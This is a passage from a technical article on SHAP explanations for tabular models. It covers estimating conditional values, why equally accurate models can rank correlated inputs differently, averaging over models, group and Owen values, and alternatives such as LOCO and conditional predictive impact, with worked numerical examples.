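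The Adult dataset also shows that low correlation among continuous inputs is a poor reason to assume independence. The average correlation is 0.06, but the best method reduced the score from 0.041 to 0.026. Much of the dependence probably involves the categorical inputs. For example, education appears both as a category and as a number.

### Choosing a method

The advice from the 2023 comparison depends on the data and on how many predictions need explaining:

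- If the inputs are almost independent, assume independence.
- If the data fit a known distribution, use it. Skewed continuous inputs may fit better after a transformation.
- If the distribution is unknown or the inputs are mixed, use trees, the autoencoder or separate regressions that resemble the model.
- If there are many cases to explain, regressions have an advantage. They can be slow to train, but then produce explanations almost instantly. In one simulation, the Gaussian method needed about 9 seconds per case, while one type of regression explained all 250 cases in half a second.
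- If there are several models for the same table, sampling methods can reuse their draws, because the draws don't depend on the model.
- If there are many inputs, training one tree or regression per coalition becomes impractical. The autoencoder and surrogate regression remain possible, probably with lower accuracy.

The current version of the R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) includes all of these approaches and has a Python version, shaprpy. It also has a method for tables with only categorical inputs that calculates the conditional probabilities by counting combinations. Users can choose different methods for different coalition sizes, such as a Gaussian method when most inputs are known, where it may be good enough, and trees or the autoencoder when many are absent. The package calculates MSE_v automatically and can plot the scores of several methods side by side.

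Two of its features can mislead users. First, both kinds of regression use a linear model by default. In the table above, separate linear regressions scored slightly worse than the independence method on both wine and Adult, so a user who keeps the default may get conditional values that are less accurate than marginal ones.

The standard deviations that shapr reports for SHAP values cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not the error in estimating v(S). The sampling error alone can be large. In a bike rental example, Jullum and colleagues used 40 of the 128 coalitions, and the SHAP value of temperature for one day was −585 with a standard deviation of 419. Using all the coalitions would remove this error but would not correct a poor model of how the inputs depend on one another.

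### When estimation error outweighs the gain

Even someone who has decided that conditional values are the right target may get closer to them by assuming independence. In the example with f = x₁ + x₂, now with any correlation r, suppose we know x₁. The marginal version ignores the correlation, which gives v a mean squared error of r². Averaging over n rows with the same x₁ avoids that bias but adds random error, with a mean squared error of (1 − r²)/n. The conditional estimate is therefore better only if

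$$n>\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}$$

For the conditional estimate to be better, it needs more than three matching rows at a correlation of 0.5, about ten at 0.3, and about 100 at 0.1. With the 19 rows per combination in the Adult example, it would be better at 0.3 but worse at 0.1. Trees and regressions need fewer exact matches because they also use rows that don't match exactly, but this introduces some bias, as in the dentist example.

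The simulations fit this pattern. At a correlation of 0.1, assuming independence was more accurate than the trees in four of Redelmeier and colleagues' seven settings and equally accurate in another. At 0.3 and above, the trees were more accurate in all seven. Small samples can also favor assuming independence. In the 2022 study, with five moderately dependent inputs and 100 training rows, empirical weighting had an average error of 0.105, compared with 0.097 for the independence method. With 5,000 rows, the errors were 0.028 and 0.116. The autoencoder was more accurate than both even with 100 rows, so a small table doesn't rule out conditional values, but it makes the choice of method more important.

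Even with a large table, a poor estimation method can do worse than assuming the features are independent. On Adult, with 30,000 training rows, two neural-network surrogates scored 0.045 and 0.085, compared with 0.041 for the independence method (lower is better). Their SHAP values would have looked normal, so the problem can be detected only by comparing the scores.

Anyone who reports conditional values should therefore also calculate MSE_v for the independence method. If the conditional method's score isn't clearly lower, its estimates are probably no closer to the true conditional values than the marginal ones are. The test cases should not include rows used to train the estimator, because a flexible regression can memorise the model's outputs for those rows, which makes its MSE_v too low.

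A method with a lower score can still rank the inputs wrongly. One way to check the ranking is to compute the SHAP values with the two best-scoring methods, and again after refitting each method on a random half of the training rows. If two inputs swap ranks, the data don't support a firm order between them. It also helps to calculate the score separately for people in rare categories, such as the few dentists in a table, because the overall average can hide large errors for them.

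## Would an equally accurate model give the same ranking?

A SHAP ranking describes one trained model, but a bank may refit its credit model every year, and a researcher who repeats a study has to train a new one. The new model may predict just as well and still rank the inputs differently. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the ranking describe this model correctly?
- Would an equally accurate model give the same ranking?
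- Does the ranking match the process that produced the data?

A feature's importance to a model can differ from its importance to the outcome. Loecher's Titanic forest used the passenger number, so giving the number some importance correctly described the forest but not what mattered for survival.

### Repeating the explanation or the training

SHAP software samples coalitions and background rows, so its estimates can vary even when the model, the value function and therefore the exact SHAP values are fixed. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests of whether this sampling error could have changed the order. One procedure compares the top input with every input below it, then does the same for the second input, and stops at the first rank that fails the test. If three ranks pass, the top three are in the right order with a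 probability of, say, at least 90%. This guarantee applies only to the model tested, not to other equally accurate models.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares this noise with the effect of retraining, using four datasets and five kinds of model. The researchers first explained each test case five times with the same model, using a new set of 100 background rows each time. They then kept the explanation settings fixed and trained the model five times with different random seeds. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did. The reverse was true on the two large datasets, with about 45,000 rows each. A likely reason is that models trained on more data differ less between training runs, while the background stayed at 100 rows.

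The noise can change which input ranks first. For a neural network trained on one of the large datasets, which covers loan defaults, the top input differed between two explanations of the same prediction by the same model in 43% of comparisons. These are rankings for single cases, in which several inputs often have nearly equal SHAP values.

The study does not fully separate background sampling from coalition sampling. For Kernel SHAP, this probably matters only for the dataset with 16 inputs, because the limit of 1,024 coalitions is enough to cover every coalition when a dataset has ten or fewer inputs. More computation would reduce the noise from both kinds of sampling, but it would not remove the differences between retrained models.

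### Why accurate models can rely on different inputs

Suppose an outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and both inputs are standard normal with correlation r. The best model gives each input a weight of 1 and has a mean squared error of 1. A model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 differs from it by 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which adds 0.5(1 − r) to the error. Without correlation, the error rises to 1.5. At r = 0.9 it rises only to 1.05, and at r = 0.99 to 1.005, because x₁ − x₂ is nearly always close to zero when the correlation is that high.

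A model with the weights swapped has exactly the same error. With marginal SHAP values, x₁ is three times as important as x₂ in one model and a third as important in the other. Conditional values are closer together (0.92 and 0.78 at r = 0.9), but the ranking still reverses between the two models.

How often this happens in practice depends on the gap between the two inputs and on how much the models vary. For linear regression, we can calculate it. Let the true weights be 1.1 and 0.9, and let the analyst fit the model to a new sample of 200 rows each time. The difference between the estimated weights averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of

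$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{200\,(1-r)}}$$

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Samples that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 42% |

If the true weights were equal, both orders would be equally likely at any correlation, including zero. Correlation makes them almost equally likely even when the weights differ. More data makes the order more stable, and with 20,000 rows it would almost never reverse at r = 0.9.

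### A ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this disagreement into a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if input j has a higher importance than input k in a model, the ranking for that model puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one of any two inputs above the other, with no ties.

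The Rashomon property is the assumption that, for two correlated inputs j and k, one model ranks j higher in importance and another ranks k higher. It is named after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event.

A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for the second model, but k has the higher importance there, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Putting k above j causes the same problem with the first model. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

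The proof does not depend on the Shapley formula, so the theorem applies to any importance measure. The theorem does not imply that SHAP is wrong for a fixed model. With exact values and no ties, the SHAP ranking of a single model is faithful and complete, but it is not guaranteed to hold for other models.

The theorem also doesn't show how often rankings change, since its assumption holds even if only one model in a million ranks the inputs differently. The proof doesn't use correlation or accuracy, which matter only as reasons to expect that two models with different rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues argue for this by considering inputs that play interchangeable roles in the process that produced the data. Swapping two such inputs inside a model gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. If training doesn't favor either input, any fixed order is then wrong for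 half of the models.

The paper's description of the ranking as a "coin flip" holds only for correlated inputs of similar importance. In its data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, three pairs of inputs had correlations of at least 0.5, including age and length of credit history at 0.86. None of these pairs had an unstable ranking, because one input in each was clearly more important.

They also argue that conditional SHAP values don't escape the theorem when two inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. The example with swapped weights supports this. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, however, because they used the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which gives marginal values. They acknowledge that this setting only approximates what they wanted to test.

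### The first input chosen in boosted trees

Boosted-tree software adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left. If x₁ and x₂ carry nearly the same signal, a tiny difference in the training rows can decide which one the first tree splits on. If it splits on x₁, it removes part of the shared signal from the errors, so x₂ has less left to explain. According to Caraker and colleagues, x₁ keeps an advantage in later trees, an effect they call first-mover bias.

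To estimate its size, they note that once x₁ is known, only a fraction 1 − r² of the variance of x₂ remains. In their simplified model with T trees, the first input gets T/(2 − r²) splits and the other gets (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the two inputs is

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

This is 1.3 at r = 0.5 and 5.3 at r = 0.9. Real boosted trees are much less lopsided. The table compares the formula with split counts from simulations in XGBoost:

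| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |

The formula assumes that a tree captures all of an input's signal. A single split only separates high values from low ones, so it captures at most 2/π (64%) of the variance of a normally distributed input. Caraker and colleagues therefore change the formula to 1/(1 − αr²). For trees with one split, the best fit is α = 0.60, which gives 1.95 at r = 0.9.

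Even with the correction, the formula doesn't hold for deeper trees. At depth 6, the ratio is already 1.65 at r = 0.3 and rises only slightly as r increases, so most of the imbalance must come from something other than the strength of the correlation.

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by simulating groups of five equally important inputs with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, SHAP importance became more concentrated on some inputs within a group. When they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat.

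They also report that a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible ranking of all the methods they tried. This is weaker evidence for first-mover bias because the large model was less accurate than an ordinary tuned model, with a typical prediction error of 0.73 compared with 0.61, and because its ranking was also the least reproducible when the inputs were uncorrelated.

### A survey of 77 datasets

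To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at all pairs of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if the less common order appeared in at least 3 of the 20 models (more than 10%), and a dataset unstable if it had at least one such pair.

By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs, and one pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, even if neither input matters much to the model. The 68% is therefore not the share of datasets in which the top input changes.

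Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound, because a pair that reverses in exactly 10% of models has only a 32% chance of passing the threshold. But the figure can also be too high, because a pair that reverses in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of passing. In a table with 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one passes would be about 90% if the pairs were independent.

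Their results for a well-known breast cancer dataset, whose 30 inputs measure cell nuclei in tissue samples, show more about which pairs change places. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed 48% of the time. The order of "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importances, reversed 2% of the time.

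Some of this instability comes from the data rather than the seed. In the breast cancer data, 37% of all pairs were unstable when each model had its own random split into training and test rows, compared with 23% when all the models shared the same split.

### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, DASH, is to train about 25 models independently and average each input's global importance over them. Chance preferences for one input or another then tend to cancel. Suppose the difference in importance between two inputs has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models. With M models, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to σ/√M. To keep the chance of averaging into the wrong order below 5%, the analyst needs

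$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In one simulation, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversals among correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. But for worst perimeter and worst area, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120 models. With 25, the averaged order still reversed 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare with the first.

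If two inputs are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can settle their order. In theory their averages are equal, which makes the ranking stable but incomplete. In practice two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst has to declare the tie. Caraker and colleagues use the test statistic

$$Z=\frac{|\text{average difference}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across the trained models. They report a tie if Z is below 1.96. For worst perimeter and worst area, 25 models would give a Z of about 0.75, which is a tie. (An analyst can also report tied inputs as a group.)

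Even when the averages have a clear order, the next model may not have the same one. With 1,000 models, Z for this pair would be about 4.7, but a single new model would still reverse the order about 44% of the time. A study should report the share of models that agree with the averaged order as well as the averages.

The choice of which independent models to average seems to matter less than having several. Caraker and colleagues compared the best of 30 tuned models, a plain average over 30 seeds, and the full DASH procedure, which also varies the models' settings and selects models that rely on different inputs. They repeated each method 50 times and calculated the average rank correlation between the repeats:

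| Data | Single best model | Average over seeds | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, r = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

They also report that averaging is more accurate on the simulated data. However, they define the correct ranking as one that shares importance equally within each correlated group, which averaging tends to produce.

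Averaging over seeds helps only if changing the seed changes the model. In XGBoost it doesn't by default, because every tree uses every row and column. The sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* changes only the seed, so it would train 25 identical models and show no instability. To get different models, the analyst has to turn on row or column sampling, or train each model on a different sample of rows.

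Changing the seed also can't show what would happen with new data. In an experiment that combined seven simulated datasets with seven seeds, the full procedure reduced the variation between seeds by 86% but the variation between datasets by only 31%.

The averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, and may not match the model in use. In a simulated lending example, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. They recommend giving applicants the averaged reasons, which would be more consistent. But an applicant who asks why the lender's model rejected them needs that model's reasons.

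### From the model to the data

Researchers often read SHAP values as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, another explanation method, and found that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data.

The study tested this practice by simulating outcomes from linear formulas and comparing the explanations with each input's true effect per unit. The explanations often differed from the true effects in sign and ranking, even when the inputs were independent and the model predicted well. Some disagreement is inevitable because a SHAP value also depends on how far the input is from its mean. Dividing by that distance can recover the effect. In the earlier blood-pressure example, dividing salt's SHAP value of −6 by its distance of −3 grams gives +2 per gram.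 This adjustment improved the results for SHAP, and averaging over several accurate models also showed promise, but neither fully solved the problem.

Cickovic and Serafino examined the same question for global rankings in a Bank of England staff experiment. With correlated inputs, the typical rank agreement with the true weights fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. The models, the explanations or both could have caused the drop. In many runs, at least one of the three strongest true drivers fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

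Of the four kinds of model trained, linear regression should be the easiest to analyse. With 50,000 rows, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and noise with a variance of 1, the difference between the estimated weights has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The fitted weights would therefore be almost correct, and so would the ranking by marginal SHAP values, provided the inputs vary by similar amounts.

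Conditional SHAP values could produce a different ranking even for a perfect model, because they split credit between correlated inputs. The post doesn't specify the version of SHAP, so a low score for the linear regression would be hard to interpret.

One misranked input can also lower the score sharply. If a method puts the most important of ten inputs last but ranks the other nine in the right order, the rank correlation is only 0.45. A score in the reported range can therefore mean one serious error or many small ones. Also comparing each SHAP ranking with the fitted model's weights, which is easy for linear regression, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation.

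## Does scoring groups of inputs solve the problem?

If two inputs are so alike that an equally accurate model could swap them, an analyst can score them together instead of deciding how they share credit. A group value is a Shapley value in which a set of inputs counts as one player. The inputs in a group are either all known or all absent. With K groups, the value of group j is

$$\phi_{G_j}=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl(v(G_T\cup G_j)-v(G_T)\bigr)$$

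where G_T contains every input in the groups listed in T. This is the usual formula with groups in place of inputs, so the axioms hold for groups. It also needs far less computation. Fifty inputs have about 10¹⁵ coalitions, but five groups have only 32.

Many analysts instead calculate a SHAP value for each input and add up the values in each group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that this gives the same result as scoring the groups directly if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Otherwise the results can differ, as in the model f = a × b × c with independent inputs that average zero. When all three inputs equal 1, each gets a third of the credit, so a and b add up to two thirds. Scored as a group, a and b get only half. The expected output is zero unless both the group and c are known, so the two split the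 credit equally.

In simulations with ten normally distributed inputs, the gap between a group's Shapley value and the sum of its inputs' individual Shapley values generally grew with the correlation between groups. Jullum and colleagues also report a large gap for a model with non-linear interactions between pairs of inputs from different groups, even when the inputs were independent. That result is puzzling because the two methods should agree exactly when inputs are independent and interact only in pairs, but sampling error may explain it.

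### One correlated pair and one independent input

The main theoretical argument for scoring groups comes from Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021). In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, they prove that, for any model, each group's marginal and conditional values are equal if the groups are independent of one another.

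Their example is the model f = x₂ × x₃, in which x₁ is correlated with x₂ but the model doesn't use it. Let all three inputs be standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, and let x₃ be independent of both. For the case (1, 1, 1), the value function is:

| Inputs known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one input | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0.9 |
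| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₁ and x₃ are known, which splits the correlated pair. Grouping x₁ with x₂ removes that coalition from the calculation. More generally, whenever the groups are independent, knowing the values in some groups doesn't change the distribution of the others, so it makes no difference whether the absent values are drawn conditionally. Every spliced input is also realistic, because the values within a group always come from the same row.

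| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total for the pair | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs, marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single inputs, conditional | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Group value, either version | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owen value, marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owen value, conditional | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the conditional values puts x₃ well ahead of the pair, while the group values are equal.

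The Owen value also gives each member a share. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Here that rules out the two orders in which x₃ comes between x₁ and x₂, leaving four. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) describes an equivalent two-step calculation that first divides the credit among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members by a second Shapley calculation. The members' values therefore add up to the group value. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several inputs belong to the same source of evidence, such as related warning signs of fraud.

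But the choice between marginal and conditional values still matters within the group, as the last two rows show. A simpler rule, the two-step Shapley value, gives each member the credit it would get if no other group took part, then splits the rest of the group's credit equally. In this example, it gives x₁ and x₂ 0.25 each. The unused input gets credit even in the marginal version, so this rule is a poor way to find out which columns a model uses.

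### Copies, categories and recoded columns

Grouping also removes the effect of an exact copy, even when inputs interact. In the earlier model f = a × b, adding a copy of b raised a's conditional credit to 0.67. Grouping b with its copy returns a's credit to 0.5 and gives the group the other 0.5. Adding more copies of b to the group would not change these values.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping the columns of a categorical input in the same way. In the fraud example, this gives country the same value it has as a single input, 0.4725.

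*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) extends this to numeric columns that a lender could record in more than one way. One lender counts payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Another records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both pairs contain the same information.

In the example, an applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and none less than three months late. The baseline is a row of zeros, for which the predicted probability of default is close to 0. With the first coding, either the count of long delays or a third, unrelated input is enough to raise the probability to nearly 1, so late payments get half of the attribution. With the second coding, either late-payment column or the third input is enough, so late payments get two thirds in total, although the model makes the same predictions.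 When the two late-payment columns are scored as a group, they get half with both codings.

Sums of SHAP values can also move in the wrong direction. In another example, raising the number of late payments from 2 to 4 lowered the combined SHAP value of the late-payment inputs from 1.33 to 1.17, even though late payments can only increase the model's predicted risk. The group value stayed at about 1. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in real credit data. When they changed one of a client's late payments from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late, the sum for late payments fell, but the Owen total did not. Their guarantee applies to comparisons with a fixed baseline row. With conditional values and dependent groups, a worse payment record could still lower the group's value, because it also changes the distribution of the other inputs used to compute v.

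### Stability across models

Scoring correlated inputs as a group can also make the explanations of equally accurate models more similar. In the earlier example, one model gave two correlated inputs weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and another swapped the weights. The difference between the two models' marginal values for x₁ has a standard deviation of 1. For the pair's group value, the difference is x₁ − x₂, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

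Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version. The root-mean-square difference between two models' conditional SHAP values for an input, taken over real cases, can't exceed the root-mean-square difference between the models' predictions. Marginal values for single inputs have no such limit, but marginal values for groups of inputs do if the groups are independent of each other.

They tested this with an outcome that was 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, where x₁ was nearly a copy of x₂ and x₃ was independent of both. Two kinds of boosted-tree model made predictions that differed by 0.09. Their marginal values differed by 0.18 for x₁ and 0.19 for x₂, but their group values for the pair differed by 0.05. They then trained five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise in the inputs, and compared each model with the true formula. The predictions were off by 0.06 to 0.07. The marginal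 values of x₁ were off by up to 0.67, and the pair's group values by at most 0.04.

The groups in these simulations were independent by design. The results were less clear on real data about credit-card customers, with 20 inputs and two kinds of boosted-tree model. With 15, 12, 10 or 6 groups, group values differed less between the models than single-input values did. But the total difference fell to about the size of the difference in predictions only with six groups. Coarser groups are more stable but less informative: a single group containing every input would satisfy the limit for any pair of models, but its value would only be the prediction minus the reference.

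### Forming the groups

Subject knowledge can be used to group inputs. Jullum and colleagues did this with data on 10,302 car-insurance customers and a random forest that predicted whether a customer would make a claim. They sorted the inputs into personal information, track record and car details. They used conditional inference trees to estimate the conditional expectations because the data included continuous, discrete and categorical inputs. Three groups require only six conditional expectations, compared with more than eight million for 23 single inputs.

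For a 37-year-old father whose licence had been revoked and who had ten penalty points, track record greatly increased the predicted probability of a claim. For a single mother of four, personal information increased it most. The researchers find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive. But personal information also includes her income, education, job and several other inputs, so her group value can't confirm that explanation. Income also affects which car people buy, so the groups are probably dependent, and marginal values could give a different result.

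The other approach is to group inputs by how strongly they depend on one another. Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. It lays many different grids over a scatter plot of two inputs and finds the one that gives the highest score:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(X,Y)=\max_{\text{grids}}\frac{I(\text{column};\text{row})}{\log\min(\text{number of columns},\ \text{number of rows})}$$

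Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a point's column in the grid reduces uncertainty about its row. MIC ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the inputs are independent. Continuous, ordinal and 0/1 inputs can be placed on a grid. Unordered categories have no natural place on an axis, so calculating mutual information directly from the category counts is safer.

The clustering starts with each input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the lowest average 1 − MIC. The analyst cuts the resulting tree at a chosen height to get the groups. In a simulation with seven inputs, some linked by a square, a sine wave or a circle, cutting at 0.7 recovered the three true groups. Clustering on ordinary correlation with the same cut-off found only one linked pair and left the other five inputs ungrouped.

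MIC measures dependence between only two inputs at a time, so it can miss dependence among three. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses, and x₃ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Every pair is independent, so MIC provides no basis for merging any of them, yet any two inputs determine the third. For the model f = x₃ and the case (1, 0, 1), the marginal SHAP values are 0, 0 and 0.5, while the conditional values are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.33.

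An analyst can also keep the whole tree and apply the Owen value at every level, so that each branch's value is the sum of the values below it. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) calculate that a three-level hierarchy can reduce the evaluations for 50 inputs from about 10¹⁵ to 4,096. They also found that the explanations depended heavily on the hierarchy. Their detailed comparisons use images, where a good hierarchy follows the outlines of objects. Tables have no such outlines, so these results are little help in choosing a hierarchy for tabular data.

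### Large groups and hidden members

When groups are dependent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP also disagree about group values, though only slightly if the dependence is weak. Suppose two groups each behave like one standard normal input, with a correlation of 0.2 and weights of 3 and 1. When both inputs equal 1, the marginal group values are 3 and 1, and the conditional ones are 2.8 and 1.2. Analysts can check their own groups by calculating both versions. With five groups, this takes only 30 conditional expectations for each case. If the two versions rank the groups differently, the groups are still dependent enough for the choice of version to matter.

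A group's score also depends on how the analyst groups the other inputs. In the model f = a × b × c, input c gets a third of the credit if all three stand alone, but half if a and b form a group. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a similar problem in sharing credit among owners of training data, where an owner can earn more by splitting a dataset into several smaller ones. Splitting a group of inputs can raise its total, as it does for a and b (from a half to two thirds), or lower it, as in the example with f = x₂ × x₃, where the pair's conditional total falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

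Large groups can dominate a ranking. In the credit-card data, a customer's credit limit ranked above each of the six monthly bill amounts, but the six bills as a group ranked above the credit limit. Separate scores can understate the importance of closely related inputs like these, because it is split across six columns. But a group can also rank high only because it combines many unrelated effects. Suppose ten independent standard normal inputs each add 1 point per unit to the output, and another adds 2 points. The single input has a global importance of 1.60, twice that of any of the ten. As a group, the ten score 2.52 and rank first. A chart of group values should therefore show how many inputs each group contains, and analysts should not group unrelated inputs only to shorten the chart.

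A group can have a low score even when each of its members affects the model's output. In the model f = x₁ − x₂, with a correlation of 0.9, each input has a marginal global importance of 0.80, but the pair scores only 0.36 because their effects mostly cancel. In a fairness audit, grouping sex with closely related inputs makes it harder for a developer to hide the influence of sex by moving weight to one of the others. But the group score can't separate the effect of sex from legitimate effects of the other inputs, and it may be close to zero if those effects have opposite signs.

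## Which other methods can rank dependent and mixed inputs?

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, but many of its users want to know something else, such as whether a column is worth keeping, how the output responds to an input, or what would change one decision. They can find this out more directly with other methods.

An invented case helps to compare these methods. A patient's outcome is 2x₁ + x₂, plus a clinic effect and random noise. Both x₁ and x₂ are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.95. Three equally common clinics, A, B and C, add −1, 0 and +1 points and are unrelated to the other inputs. The model has learned this formula exactly. With marginal SHAP, the global importances are 1.60 for x₁, 0.80 for x₂ and 0.67 for clinic, so clinic ranks last.

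### Does an input improve the predictions?

The simplest test is to remove the input, retrain the model and see how much worse it predicts. This is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Let μ be the best prediction of the outcome Y from all inputs, and μ₋ⱼ the best prediction without input j. The score is

$$\psi_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j})^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu-\mu_{-j})^2\bigr]$$

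A model without x₁ can estimate it as 0.95x₂. The error in this estimate has variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and x₁ has a coefficient of 2, so the squared error of the model rises by 4 × 0.0975 = 0.39. For x₂ the rise is 0.10. Clinic can't be predicted from the other inputs in the table, so removing it raises the squared error by the full variance of its effect, 0.67, and it now ranks first.

LOCO never runs a model on spliced rows, and it works with any type of input as long as the analyst removes all the columns of a categorical input together. But it needs one extra model per input, and the result depends on how well those models fit. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear outcome with 21 correlated inputs. Ordinary random forests underestimated the importance of the main input, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first,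 and then a forest to its residuals, worked better, although a linear outcome favours that approach. The usual confidence intervals for LOCO are also unreliable when the true score is close to zero, as it is for an input that nearly duplicates another.

Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that if v(S) measures predictive accuracy, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all subsets of the inputs. They see little reason to average over subsets that nobody would use as a model. They also show that averaging doesn't remove the effect of correlation. If d inputs are identical and the outcome is βX₁ plus noise, LOCO gives every input zero. The Shapley value gives each input β²/d, even those with no effect, which is also close to zero when d is large.

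### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, ask what LOCO would be if the input were independent of the others but the outcome depended on the inputs in the same way. With x for the input of interest and z for the rest, decorrelated LOCO is

$$\psi_0=\iint\bigl(\mu(x,z)-\mu_0(z)\bigr)^2\,p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz,\qquad \mu_0(z)=\int\mu(x,z)\,p(x)\,dx$$

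In the clinic example, this gives 4 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0.67 for clinic, whatever the correlation.

The distribution p(x)p(z) covers combinations that don't occur in the data, so decorrelated LOCO depends on off-support predictions, just as marginal SHAP does. The 2021 simulations show the effect in four examples with 10,000 rows each. Confidence intervals based on random forests contained the true score in only 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of runs. These figures rose to 97%, 92%, 98% and 85% when the researchers assumed that x has a linear effect that can vary with z, and used additive models for the rest. But the same approach failed completely in one example when they used linear regressions instead of additive models.

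By 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman preferred a simpler correction, which divides the LOCO score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs don't explain. The corrected score for x₁ is 0.39 / 0.0975 = 4, the square of its coefficient. The correction is exact for linear models and often helps with others. It fails when one input is an exact copy of another, because it divides zero by zero, and an unordered category has no variance to divide by until someone assigns it numbers. The 2021 definition is easier to apply to mixed tables, but it is no easier to estimate.

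### Replacing an input with a realistic substitute

Conditional predictive impact (CPI) scores each input without retraining the model. The analyst trains one model and predicts the outcomes of new cases twice, once with their real values and once with one input replaced by a synthetic substitute. The substitute is consistent with the case's other inputs but adds no information about the outcome beyond what they provide. The score is the average rise in prediction error, and a paired t-test checks whether the rise could be due to chance.

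For the best possible model under squared error, replacing an input with an independent draw from its distribution given the other inputs raises the expected error by exactly twice the LOCO score. The real and substitute values vary around the same conditional mean, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. In the clinic example, the scores are 0.78, 0.20 and 1.33.

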